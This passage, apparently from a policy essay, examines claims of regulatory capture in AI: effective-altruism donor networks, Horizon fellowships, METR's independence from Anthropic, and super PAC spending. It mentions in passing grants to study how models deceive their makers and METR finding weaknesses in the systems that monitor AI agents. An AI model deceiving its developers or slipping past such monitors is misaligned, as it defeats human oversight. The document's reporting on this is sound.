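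Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for start-ups. That claim fairly described its objections to the early drafts of SB 1047, but it is a weaker defence of the firm's criticism of SB 53, whose main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The firm could reasonably answer that its start-ups hope to grow past that line and that legislators may lower it, but both concerns are about what might happen later.

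Capture theorists also worry about people who move between an industry and the government that oversees it. Andreessen complained in 2023 that a cartel would hire "huge numbers of people out of government". Amodei says that every major AI company, including Anthropic, has hired policy experts from recent administrations, and OpenAI has since hired Ball. Sacks moved from venture capital to the White House. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was a hypocrite to accuse Anthropic of capture when he and several colleagues came from wealthy technology interests. It also asked whether Anthropic was a hypocrite to talk of fear while raising billions to build AI.

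The critics have usually had better access to this administration than Anthropic has. Sacks and Andreessen sit on the president's science council, while the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic. If Amodei's strategy is to win over the officials who would regulate him, it has worked poorly.

Sacks himself has been open to the FINRA-style industry body that Hassabis proposed, though Stigler would probably have been suspicious of it. Such a body might be quicker and better informed than a federal agency. But if its largest members paid for it and supplied its experts, they could write standards that are easier for Google to meet than for a new laboratory. Government supervision would limit this only if the supervisors understood the technology well enough to object.

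## Do a few donors direct the case for AI regulation?

Many of the non-profits that ask for AI regulation sell no AI products, so critics explain their position by their funding. They say a small network of donors funds the research on AI risk, the advocacy groups, the congressional fellows and the evaluators, then presents them all as independent voices.

Most of the donors the critics name belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many members later came to see AI as a threat to humanity and went to work on the problem at non-profits and AI companies.

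### How the charge developed

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, the largest EA grant-maker on AI, so legislators were getting free staff from a donor with strong views about the laws those legislators were writing.

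The claim about funding was accurate. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to tax records that Granted AI compiled. That was about 98% of the foundation grants to Horizon on record. Open Philanthropy, which advised the couple, usually recommended the grants that Good Ventures paid.

The donors' influence is harder to establish. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973, and a member of Congress can ignore a fellow's advice. But dozens of societies fund those fellows, while Horizon depended heavily on one couple's money. The donors may have hoped for a licensing law, but none passed.

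The money became harder to follow after that. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard's charitable programme. Both manage donor-advised funds, where a donor recommends gifts from an account but the tax filing names only the charity that holds it. *Financial Transparency*, from MATS, a group that trains AI safety researchers, records $11.8 million given through National Philanthropic Trust by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Horizon's $7.5 million may also have come from Coefficient, but the trust serves many donors, so the filing doesn't settle the question. Any group that places staff in Congress has good reason to name the people behind such gifts.

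In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Trump officials took up the charge. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Effective altruism was also a convenient target for a Republican administration because 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey by the movement's forum.

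The *Stanford Review*, a right-leaning student newspaper that Sacks once edited, published a longer version of the charge in October. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the July letter in which AI company employees asked for the means to pace development. Amodei had hired Guidelight's head, Page Hedley, as an adviser at OpenAI in 2017, and Hedley later worked for the EA grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Hedley's co-founder, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee funded mostly by a group Anthropic supports.

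Most of these links are on the public record, but they support a much smaller claim than premeditation. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and helping with a letter a week later is ordinary work for advocacy groups. These groups can circulate a letter, but they can't make more than a thousand employees sign it, especially when many of those employees own shares that might lose value in a slowdown.

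Some of the article's evidence is also weak. It presents the FRONTIER Act as part of the reaction to the attack, although the sponsors had published a draft in June. It says Lieu and Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic, but federal law bars companies from giving to candidates' campaigns. The OpenSecrets totals it cites combine gifts from a company's political committee and its employees. It also ties Adler to EA partly through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for promoting technological progress.

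### Research grants and policy grants

Coefficient Giving gives far more than the other donors whose recent grants are public. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and starting organisations. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. That is an enormous sum for a field of non-profits, although Anthropic was earning $1 billion every six days by August. The money covers technical work and fieldbuilding, so it isn't a lobbying budget.

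The policy grants on record are smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists $11.5 million in grants over two years to the think tank, which works on AI standards and international governance. Other donors also fund policy work. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pooled fund for work on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and journalism. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, got most of its wealth from Vitalik Buterin, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, Politico reported.

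| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million | 2026 | Technical research |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | 2026 | Technical research |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | 2026 | Data and forecasts |
| Coefficient Giving | MATS | $15.5 million | 2025 | Research training |
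| Good Ventures | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | 2023 | Policy fellowships |
| Open Philanthropy | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million for two years | 2025 | Policy research |
| Open Philanthropy | Foundation for American Innovation | $976,000 | 2023–24 | Policy research and advocacy |
| Humanity AI | 12 organisations | $8 million, with $10 million more promised | 2026 | Public-interest work on AI |
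| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 | Research and advocacy |

These are only some of the grants, so they can't show what share of the money goes to policy. Research and policy work also overlap. Epoch AI's *Funders* says Epoch neither lobbies nor recommends policies, but Epoch's estimates of how many developers a compute threshold would cover are useful to anyone drafting one. Epoch also does paid work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Critics are right that research money can affect legislation. Still, other scientists can check the results of a grant to study how models deceive their makers, which is less true of a grant to argue for a particular law.

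The network's ties are personal as well as financial. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of the funder's staff are involved in, or close to, organisations that benefit from its grants.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

The charge matters most for evaluators, because their work is useful only if people trust it. Constantin reports that when Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, Sacks questioned its independence.

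Bass (2026) made the strongest version of the argument in a post on X soon afterwards. Good Ventures funds much of the AI safety field and holds Anthropic shares that Bass values at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Bass argued that METR can't risk damaging Anthropic because many of METR's supporters would lose their money if the company failed, and concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll".

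METR's account contradicts that conclusion. METR says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. The funders it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

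A weaker version of Bass's argument still stands. A charity's staff can know which findings would be unwelcome without being told what to write. METR takes money from a pooled fund at Longview and from donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. AI companies also give METR a lot of free use of their models, and it can't examine unreleased ones without the companies' permission.

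Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts more weight on friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

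The pattern extends beyond METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced shared donors and former colleagues across many of the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which campaigns for independent evaluation. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that set up the oil industry's inspectors. He also quotes METR's own conflict policy, which asks whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading about every conflict. Some of these ties probably would reduce a reasonable person's trust that much.

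The terms of evaluators' access to AI companies matter at least as much as the donors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR's embedded staff publish, though it can require redactions. OpenAI's terms are similar, except that OpenAI can also ask for delays.

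Anthropic's deal with the consultancy Accenture creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

METR's published work gives some idea of how independent it is in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that was serving Anthropic or trying to spread alarm would have had little reason to publish both findings. METR staff have also found new weaknesses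 in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is less reassuring. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know important evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

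Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A law could deal with this problem, and with part of the funding problem, by guaranteeing evaluators access and paying them from a levy on all developers. Doubts about METR are therefore a better argument for public oversight than for leaving companies alone.

### The other side's money

Industry money has also gone into politics on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 to oppose strict AI regulation. Much of the super PAC's money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI, including Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports tighter rules. Meta has funded its own political committees for state races.

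*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026), using filings up to 13 November, counts $777.4 million of outside spending in House and Senate primaries. The two AI networks therefore accounted for roughly one dollar in 15 of that spending.

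The committees were much less active in the general election. By 29 October, five days before the vote, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to an associated non-profit, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. But a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigns. So critics are right that Anthropic pays to promote regulation. By the same standard, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz pay to prevent it. Ball now works at the company Brockman helps to run.

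The Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works and Ball is still a non-resident fellow, has taken EA money too. Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for its work on AI safety policy in June 2023. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records another $423,500 in July 2024, an "exit grant" to support the think tank as the funding ended. Between the two grants, Hammond published his *95 Theses*, which criticized most proposed AI regulation, so the funding evidently didn't secure his agreement.

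FAI also has mainstream donors. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* describes general support for FAI, which works to strengthen Congress. Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records $1.7 million in 2025 for a project on reforming the federal government. Packard also funds METR and has given $75,000 to Horizon, so if sharing a donor proved coordination, FAI would be in the same network as the groups its fellows criticise.

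### When five groups share a donor

Shared funding should still affect how much weight people give to agreement among research groups. Suppose a group would endorse a claim about AI risk 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One endorsement would double the odds that the claim is true. Five groups that independently endorsed it would raise the odds 32-fold (2^5). If all five followed one donor's judgement, their agreement would only double the odds.

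Real grantees fall somewhere in between, since a donor tends to pick people who already share its outlook but doesn't write their papers. A senator who hears the same warning from five EA-funded groups should count it as more than one opinion and fewer than five. If the groups would say the same thing whatever the facts, their endorsements would be worthless, but the warning would be no less likely to be true than before. To show that it's false, a critic has to examine the warning itself. Much of the evidence comes from outside the network. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and many academic researchers have said in surveys that they worry about catastrophe.

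Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, looks at the same relationships and concludes nearly the opposite, that EA has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them and too willing to hand the future to AI. Bass fears that a donor with billions in Anthropic shares will pay for exaggerated warnings. But that donor also has a reason not to fund a campaign to stop Anthropic, since a long pause could greatly reduce the shares' value.

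The closure of the Center for AI Policy fits Williams's complaint better than Bass's. The group wrote the strictest licensing bill of 2024, then closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Coefficient was doubling its spending on AI safety at the time, so a network determined to get licensing could easily have kept the group open. The closure also shows that donors have power even when they don't dictate anyone's conclusions, because they decide which proposals have staff to promote them.

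### Does public concern depend on the network?

In Pew Research Center surveys, public concern about AI hasn't closely followed EA spending, which it should have done if EA money had created the fear. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was still about half in 2025, although Coefficient had more than doubled its technical AI safety spending since 2024. Advocates may have contributed to the 2023 rise, since the pause letter came out that year, and some grants take years to have an effect. Pew's question also covers every worry about AI, from lost jobs to extinction.

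Forlini cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll can't show where people got the idea. Some may have read articles by journalists supported by the Tarbell Center, which Bass says depends on the same donors as METR. Others will have heard it from Amodei and Altman, or read about the Hugging Face attack. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began their campaign against EA, so the campaign doesn't seem to have reassured people.

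Many voters also object to AI for reasons mostly unrelated to catastrophe. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. EA donors have spent most of their AI money on other issues.
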